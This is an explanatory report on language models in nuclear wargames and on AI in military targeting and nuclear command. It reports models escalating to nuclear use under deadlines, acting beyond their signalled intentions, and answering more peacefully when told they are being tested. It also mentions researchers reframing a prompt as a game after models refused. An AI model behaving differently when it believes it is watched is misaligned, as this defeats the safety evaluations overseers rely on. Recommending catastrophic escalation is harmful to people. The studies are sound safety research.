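At least one model reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder in 20 of the 21 games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, whereas a summary from King's College London, where Payne works, refers to threats of nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. The difference may arise because two of the rungs above 450 are threats, so a game could count as nuclear use without a nuclear explosion. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat but nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If those came from three different games without a nuclear strike, the share with actual nuclear use would be 81%.

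All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. The other two were accidents that happened after GPT-5.2 had chosen less escalatory actions, including a set of strikes it had described as "strictly limited to military targets". Claude never went further than threatening cities. The escalation ladder included eight options for conceding, but no model used any of them in roughly 650 choices.

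The largest change in behaviour occurred when games had a deadline. Nine open-ended games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The highest rung it reached in a typical game rose from 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900. The average choices of Claude and Gemini hardly changed.

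Payne acknowledges that the deadlines cannot be fully separated from the scenarios they came with. The wording of some scenarios pushed players towards nuclear use. In the first-strike crisis, players were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In a crisis over regime survival, they were told that "all options must be considered" despite the nuclear taboo.

The race for minerals is a better test of the deadline because its scenario text does not mention nuclear weapons, only that whoever holds more territory on turn 15 wins everything. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its mineral games, and won both. On the last turn of one, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Two games are a very small sample, but they suggest that a final deadline and a winner-takes-all goal can be enough to lead a model to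 use nuclear weapons.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time on the lowest rungs. On the middle rungs, where nuclear use begins, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. After an accident of its own, GPT-5.2 wrote in its stated reasoning that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and that this gave it an opening. It treated the accident as leverage, much as Schelling's theory of brinkmanship would suggest, although its rival could not have known that the move was a mistake.

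These explanations do not reliably show why a model made its choice. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing, so they could not simply justify a choice already made. But in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described accurately how it was losing and still held back. Payne suspects that its training rewarded restraint, and that this restraint gives way when defeat is certain. Outsiders cannot check this without details of the training.

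Payne also found that rivals stepped down after only 25% of nuclear moves. The scoring makes it hard to tell whether this is evidence against deterrence, because a player who steps down while the other stays at a high level of escalation loses territory. The rules also reward using nuclear weapons, because a threat against cities earns no more territory than a much weaker nuclear threat until a player has used one.

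The same rules led to different outcomes with different models. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of a crisis over an alliance and never went beyond talk of nuclear weapons. In the same crisis, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne followed a few crises over many turns, whereas Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked a very large number of separate questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest cover arms control, whether to seek nuclear weapons, and how hard to press another country to give them up.

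Each prompt names a real country as the decision-maker and asks the model to recommend one option from a list. Prompts about escalation offer five options: do not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The benchmark measures how often a model picks each option, since no answer counts as correct. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

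In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, compared with the 40% expected from picking options at random. The lowest rate (ERNIE) and the highest (GLM) both came from Chinese models. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended actual use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

That seems inconsistent with nuclear use in nearly all the games in Payne's tournament, but the number of choices in each game explains part of the difference. An average game contained about 31 choices. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. A model that rarely chooses a nuclear strike on single questions could therefore be much more likely to choose one at some point in a long crisis.

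The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42% of the prompts. If two officers put the same question to DeepSeek, one could easily get a nuclear threat and the other a conventional response, without either knowing about the other's answer.

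Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of answers. Some of this reflects the answer options the models were given. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" and reran a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

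The country in the prompt affected the answers more than the framing did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that warned the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

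### Which instructions change the answer

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise Alpha, the only nuclear power in a contest over an invented resource, on the last move of the game. The prompt made victory the explicit goal ("Your leadership expects you to WIN") and did not mention civilians. A nuclear launch would win immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent presented the contest as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

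In one version Alpha was already winning comfortably, so a launch was pointless. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 of their English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In one explanation, GPT-5.2 wrote in Japanese that the game had "no modeled cost", which was correct under the rules.

Some models behaved very differently depending on the language they reasoned in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far less often when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese, even when the prompt was in English. Its Japanese explanations often mentioned moral duty or millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but cannot inspect the training data to check.

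Later tests with newer models also found that small changes in wording matter. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, though not specifically a nuclear one. Half of the prompts opened with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", which made all 20 models less willing to fight. The chance of success was the strongest influence on the answers of 17 models when the sentence was absent, while civilian casualties were the strongest influence for 12 when it was included.

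| What changed | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline (Payne) | GPT-5.2's games at or above a limited nuclear strike | 17% | 100% |
| A launch became the only way to win (Touchent) | Launches by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 90% |
| An order to write out all analysis in English (Touchent) | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when already winning | 40% | 93% |
| An order to write out all analysis in Japanese (Touchent) | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when already winning | 40% | 37% |
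| A sentence announcing an alignment test (Chupilkin) | Average willingness to start a war, from 0 to 100 | 21 | 7 |

Escalation rose when a deadline made defeat final and when a losing position made a launch necessary for victory. None of the changes that raised it told a model to be aggressive. A staff that uses AI to strengthen deterrence by asking for the option most likely to make an enemy back down also sets a goal that rewards success and leaves out the harm of a mistaken war. The instructions could include that harm, but how much this would help is unknown, because none of these studies compared a model told to maximise deterrence with one also told to weigh accidental war.

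Chupilkin's result also casts doubt on reassuring safety evaluations. If a model is more peaceful when told it is being tested, an evaluation that reveals its purpose may understate how willing the model would be to use force in ordinary use.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test from November 2026, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 26 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Russian and in none when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so results for one model may not apply even to a closely related one.

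### Comparisons with human players

The New York Post, in a headline about Payne's study, called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The study cannot support that comparison because no humans played in its tournament. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues tested people.

Language models have been compared directly with people only in crises where nuclear weapons played little or no part. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but the game had no nuclear options.

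*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American graduate students in four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a US wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. The second-round agreement was hardly better than chance, since most decisions offered three to six options and random choices would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

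Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices fell in the middle of the range. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. These results do not mean that the models were more warlike than the students, who are also a weak stand-in for a president and a few generals.

Human games have a similar problem with artificial incentives. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former US arms control official, notes that the rate of nuclear use depends on a game's purpose. A game about restoring peace after a nuclear strike, for example, requires someone to launch one. Vaddi adds that some people just like to pretend to use nuclear weapons.

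### Do the games measure the model or the prompt?

A sceptic could say that these games reveal very little about the models. The games reward victory and nobody dies in them, so a model that launches may only be playing correctly. The best evidence for this is GPT-5.2, which took part in all three nuclear studies, because no single tendency towards nuclear war could explain its results. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on the benchmark, and was so restrained in Payne's open-ended games that it lost every one it played against another model.

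But the prompt cannot explain everything either. When Alpha was already winning, Touchent's identical English prompt produced launch rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. The studies measure how a particular model responds to a particular set of instructions. League and Dawson (2026) ran AI players through a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of the escalation is still unknown and needs research.

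Another objection is that the scenario will never happen. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Payne agrees that nobody proposes giving language models this decision, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also rejects the idea. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision.

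This is a good response to the headlines, but it overlooks the staff who advise leaders. As Shanahan warned, language models can shape the assessments that reach leaders without the leaders knowing. For officers who ask a model for options or forecasts, how much its answers vary may matter more than how often it recommends a launch.

### Using models to study escalation

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, makes the case for this kind of staff work. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, opposes letting AI decide on nuclear use but wants the Pentagon to use models to predict how an enemy would react. Suppose that the United States destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. In Peters's example, a model of Chinese decision-making might give these chances:

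- 68% for large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- 20% for no response
- 10% for a nuclear strike on the base in Guam
- 2% for a nuclear strike on Hawaii

A commander could also ask a model which American strike would most likely end the war and which would most likely provoke a full nuclear response. The forecast would be one input among several. Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

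Like language models, planners have no experience of nuclear war, but they already have to guess at the risks in a crisis. A model could examine far more combinations of moves than a staff could play through, but it would be hard to show that it predicts better. To tell a 2% risk from a 10% one, analysts would need the outcomes of dozens of similar crises, and no such record exists. If a model gave a precise percentage, planners could mistake a guess for a measurement.

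Payne's data offer a limited test of the models' forecasting, because the models had to predict each other's moves. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the actual move on the 1,000-point scale about two-thirds of the time, and Gemini's did so about half the time. In two games, on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack, Gemini predicted that it would stop short of nuclear use, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened.

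Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions in a game would not capture how strange individual people are. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that games that rely on language models should not inform plans or crisis response until their users can present a safety case that others can audit. One of Matlin's concerns is that a model may act as both player and referee, determining what a side attempts and what happens as a result. It can then produce escalation that no player chose. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to look for failures in the models.

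These objections might not rule out a less ambitious use. A staff could ask a model for routes to nuclear war that its planners had overlooked, then have officers check whether each step made sense. The officers would not need to trust any percentage the model attached to a route. However, the list could still omit a dangerous route, especially if the prompt had asked only for ways to win.

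## Automated and AI systems in military service

Armed forces have used automated air defences for decades, and official inquiries have examined how crews shot down the wrong aircraft. These inquiries cover decisions made in combat, which surveys and simulated crises cannot reproduce.

### Correct data aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner, the captain decided to fire, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board.

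The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded accurate sensor data. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and answering the ship's identification signals with a code that civilian aircraft use, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

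The mistake began when an operator's console once picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The console kept receiving signals from the distance the operator had set unless he changed the setting by hand to follow the airliner. He thought the code came from the airliner and announced that it was an F-14. A sailor then checked the flight schedule and found no match. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the failure to find the flight partly to poor light, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

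Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member tracking the aircraft reported that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same data on his console but passed the report on without checking. The large screens the captain was using could not show altitude. The inquiry attributes the error to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit.

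The rules made a mistake more likely. Local orders required crews to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and commanders did not have to wait for an attack before firing. The captain had less than a minute to make his final decision.

Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, but the inquiry only partly supports them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and its civilian code, but military aircraft could send that code too. The crew relied on one another's spoken reports and did not look at what Aegis showed, but they did not distrust it.

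Officials disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, had not answered radio warnings and could still have attacked from its real altitude of about 13,000 feet.

Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that displays keep vital information separate from the rest. Crist promised to correct the "assumed enemy" guidance and suggested battle simulations that would measure how stress affected crews.

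### Wrong data in the Patriot batteries

In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system trusted their equipment when it was wrong. On 22 March, a crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at its battery. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen.

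The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

- The software classified objects partly by flight path, using very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's coded identification signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. Another code might have identified it, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment.
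- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how soldiers worked with the system, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Later in the war, Patriot also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that it had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

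The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. US Patriot units mistakenly hit friendly aircraft in two engagements, or about once per 20,000 flights. But those two mistakes were 18% of the units' 11 engagements, because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. Missile warning has the same base-rate problem.

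Hawley reports that earlier tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested this assumption, and information about the fault did not reach crew training. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged its users to trust it.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. The changes the US Army announced in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* included satellite radio links and better classification software. But Hawley found that mistakes like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent" in a later test of an upgraded system, and that the test crews had not been adequately trained.

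Telling crews to trust their automated systems more might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. A separate piece of evidence, seen in time, could have helped in both cases. The Vincennes captain needed the altitude on the screen he was watching, and the Patriot crew needed data from other radars.

Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two American F/A-18s, fired at them and hit one. An investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

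### How the Maven Smart System works

Aegis and Patriot help crews defend themselves against something that is already approaching. Newer AI decision support mostly helps staff choose what to attack. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, whose primary contractor is the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains how a strike passes through it:

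1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024.
2. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and people check the labels.
3. A user selects a target. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as time, distance and fuel.
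4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimated that they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Language models let military decision-support systems answer questions in ordinary English, propose courses of action and search for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for these tasks at the start of the Iran war in February 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

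After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic challenged this in court. Models behave very differently in simulated crises, so replacing one with another could change the advice officers receive even if the interface looks the same.

### What the public figures measure

Published figures on Maven mostly measure speed, staffing and volume. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 targeting team of more than 2,000. But exercises are easier than war, and other technology also improved over those twenty years.

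In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity, citing Central Command. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Cooper describes the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software, because the totals also depend on the available aircraft and munitions and on pre-war planning.

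According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war. Public accounts do not give figures for:

- **False identifications.** If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but let a force strike ten times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes would rise fivefold.
- **Overridden advice.** A low rate of rejection could mean that the advice was good or that officers hardly checked it. To tell these apart, an evaluator would need to know how often officers were right to accept or reject it.
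- **Unintended escalation.** Nobody has reported how often Iran misread the purpose of a strike, and Central Command may have no way of knowing.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives performance figures only for speed and staffing. The harms, as with warning software, are harder to measure than the benefits.

On the first day of the war in Iran, two Tomahawk missiles mistakenly hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) recounts that Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in a Pentagon review, also blamed outdated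 intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. That headline goes too far, since AI was only one of several causes in Bloomberg's account and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. He may well be right, but an officer cannot correct a recommendation by checking it against the same outdated images it was based on.

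There is a little evidence from an earlier conflict, in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American use of AI targeting there and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This casts doubt on any assumption that AI had made targeting safer, but it does not show that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes or the rules for them could have changed at the same time.

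The number of targets struck is also a poor measure of who is winning. In late November 2026, Iran was still attacking US forces, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

### AI in nuclear command as of late 2026

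Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found few official details about AI in the nuclear command systems of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five already used older, rule-based AI. They also saw value in newer AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions, but insisted on human oversight.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) is the most recent assessment of the United States. The two analysts wrote in June that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Progress on nuclear uses had not stopped, and they gave cybersecurity for nuclear command as an example. This is an informed judgement, not an official statement, and information about secret programmes could alter this assessment.

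Official US plans link nuclear command to wider networks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that integrating nuclear command is one of five lines of effort in a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces. According to CSIS, Maven is now a core part of the same project. This does not show that Maven's output reaches missile-warning centres.

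For the other nuclear-armed states, the gap between official statements and inference is wider:

| State | Official position | Inference by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Links progress in AI to its global standing and sovereignty | Perimeter may still be in service, but whether it uses modern AI is unknown |
| China | Agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons | Technical papers suggest an interest in using machine learning to combine warning sensors |
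| Britain and France | Give AI a central place in national defence strategy | Both see benefits in early threat detection and decision support |
| India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan | Outside Saltini's study | Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate than the United States |

The technical papers show what Chinese researchers are studying, not what China's forces have installed.

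### Nuclear danger without a link to launch

AI used for conventional war could worsen a nuclear crisis even if it is not connected to nuclear launch systems. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* examines "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. It argues that the United States is increasingly using AI to predict launches and to find what it could disable to prevent them. A false prediction could lead to an attack on another country's nuclear forces. Satellites and radars could not expose the error in time because they have nothing to detect until a missile is in flight.

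Strikes on other targets could also look like an attack on nuclear forces. Suppose that one in 500 targets also serves the enemy's nuclear command, for example as a radar or communications centre, and the planners do not know this. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would hit such a site about once every ten days. At 1,000 a day, as on the first day in Iran, it would hit two a day. The enemy's leaders would see parts of their nuclear warning system fail and have little time to find out whether this was deliberate.

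The first day's strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show how a nuclear-armed government would respond to such a campaign. But other governments watched it, and a leader who expects to die in the first hours of a war has a reason to delegate or automate retaliation. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger because of a similar fear that an attack would kill the country's leaders.

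Maven could also influence a nuclear decision through the people who use it. CSIS lists the Joint Staff and the military's combatant commands among Maven's users, and senior officers from both take part in missile-warning conferences. If they had read in Maven that morning that an enemy was dispersing its missile launchers, they might take an ambiguous alarm more seriously. If that report was wrong, it could still affect their judgment after it was corrected.

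The same software could reduce some of these dangers. If planners mark nuclear-related sites as off limits, a program can check every proposed target against the list, which tired staff might fail to do. But the check protects only sites that someone has identified, and outdated intelligence could make it fail, as apparently happened in Minab.

### From targeting to missile warning

The Iran war is good evidence that US forces can strike targets quickly with AI support, but it provides little evidence about missile warning. In a war, staff search areas that contain many real targets, so the targets that software flags are probably real much more often than missile warnings are. Officers can also learn from the results of many strikes.

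Maven's time savings do not carry over easily to missile warning either. Maven saves staff hours of data collection, and a commander can often postpone a doubtful strike. In missile warning, the flight time of the enemy's missiles sets the deadline. CSET suggests that AI could shorten the US military's 72-hour cycle for planning air operations. A shorter cycle would use the saved time to act sooner rather than to check decisions.

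The Vincennes and Patriot accidents resemble missile warning more closely. The crews had minutes or seconds to decide, believed they were under attack and had permission to fire. But a single captain or an isolated battery could fire without anyone else checking the data. Nuclear warnings pass through several command posts, whose officers can compare their data, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

The developers of the Patriot missile system left a known fault for operators to catch without testing whether they could. A nuclear command could easily do the same. The Army had combat experience and could test Patriot with real aircraft, yet similar mistakes reappeared in a test held after three airmen had died. A nuclear command would have to find such a fault without any experience of fighting a nuclear war.

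## Safeguards for AI-assisted command systems

Governments have mostly responded to the danger of AI in nuclear command by promising that a person will decide whether to use the weapons. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made this promise in some form. It addresses automated launch, which Soviet planners rejected for fear of an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* and Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quote the texts, which cover different parts of the command chain.

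| State | Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2022 policy, restated in 2026, keeps a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Launch and the information behind it |
| Britain | A 2022 strategy keeps "human political control" of the weapons, whatever AI the system uses | Control by political leaders |
| France | A 2022 paper, written with the United States and Britain, closely follows the American wording | Launch and the information behind it |
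| China | Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| Russia | A May 2026 report gives human judgement "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership | No particular stage |

Britain's commitment is broader than its own strategy suggests, because it also put its name to the 2022 paper.

American law is narrower than American policy. *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards are the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The section does not mention the information the president uses to make those decisions.

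A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Planners could still use AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The ban was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill that the full House had passed with a Senate version that had only been approved in committee.

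The UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states in December 2025 to publish policies that keep command systems containing AI under human control, but its resolutions are not binding. The 2023 first draft of a US-led declaration on military AI included a similar nuclear commitment, but Kimball notes that the published version omits it. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking, and that Russian opposition had weakened the agreement.

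People caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, which supports keeping people in the decision. Doing so weakens deterrence by removing the certainty of automatic retaliation and the leverage of an automated threat, though that leverage was modest in the survey experiments. The loss is larger for a country whose leaders expect to die in a first strike than for one with submarines at sea, which loses very little. The more vulnerable country could also break a promise to keep people in the decision without outsiders noticing.

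### What a launch pledge leaves open

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines a fully automated chain that takes in sensor data and sends the national leader a confident recommendation. A human is still in the loop but knows only what the machine has supplied. Lin adds that pledges to keep a human in the loop do not make clear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets.

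Some of this work already involves AI. In a March 2026 statement to Congress, quoted by Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI was "integral" to the command's mission, "enabling the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". It is unclear from the statement whether those streams include missile warning data, and Scharre and Depp found that nuclear uses of AI were not a priority at the Pentagon. Even so, a pledge about launch does not cover the use of AI for analysis and interpretation.

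Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that human-control pledges create a false sense of security. That is a little harsh, because a pledge does rule out automated launch if the state keeps it. But it doesn't prevent a president from ordering a launch because of a false report.

Lin prefers the phrases "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but admits that neither has a firm definition. One way to make them more concrete is to ask whether an officer could use evidence the program had not processed to reject its conclusion in the time available. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could do this in November 1979, but a president who hears only a summary could not.

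### Separate channels and visible doubt

To pass that test, the satellite and radar evidence has to stay separate until it reaches the officers who compare it. This protects against a shared fault, which can make agreement between two sensors little better as evidence than a single sensor. Each type of sensor would need its own program, written by a different team, trained on different data and running on different computers. Officers would also need a way to see each feed with both programs switched off.

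False alarms in 1979 and 1980 directly support requiring two independent channels to agree before a system reports an attack. Both times, officers exposed the error by checking sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. However, a system with this requirement will miss slightly more attacks and report the rest later.

Developers are moving towards merged data. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. This is compatible with separate channels as long as officers keep both and treat the merged assessment as a third opinion.

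Officers also have to know how far to trust each report. Lin's lecture slides, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), list communicating uncertainty among the new sources of error that AI brings. Some uncertainty is statistical, as when a flash scores close to the threshold. The rest comes from ignorance, as when an event is unlike anything in the training data. A program may still report 97% confidence in such a case, but the number means very little.

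A good warning report from an AI program would show what each sensor had detected, what each should have detected by then if the attack were real, and how closely the event resembled the training data. It could also state how much more likely the evidence would be in an attack than otherwise, and leave people to judge how likely an attack was before the evidence arrived. If the program gave only a final probability, officers could not see what it had assumed about the enemy's intentions. In a crisis, they might then count the political tension twice, once in the program's figure and once in their own judgement.

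After the *Vincennes* disaster, Admiral Crowe similarly recommended that the captain's screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. There is less evidence that people under pressure make good use of stated uncertainty, and too much detail could overwhelm them. Warning officers, who train for this, are probably better able to read the full report than a president joining the call.

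### Checks without alerts

Commanders could also allow AI to trigger further checks but not to raise the alert level. This would guard against a failure like that of June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines because of random numbers on a screen. In a crisis, a rival might see such a step and respond.

In response to a weak signal, the program could direct a radar to the right part of the sky, compare the track with announced launches and call an officer. It could also look for signs of a broken sensor, which Agahi recommends because technical failures have caused several false alarms. Only an officer who had seen the separate feeds could order a military step. The program's checks take few resources and a rival cannot see them, so a low threshold suits them. In the hypothetical example of a system with 1,000 ambiguous events a year, that threshold would produce about five false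 alarms a year for a crew to investigate.

Letting the same program cancel an alarm would be risky, because an enemy who had learned to disguise an attack could get a real alarm cancelled. A safer rule would let the program mark an alarm as doubtful but not delete it.

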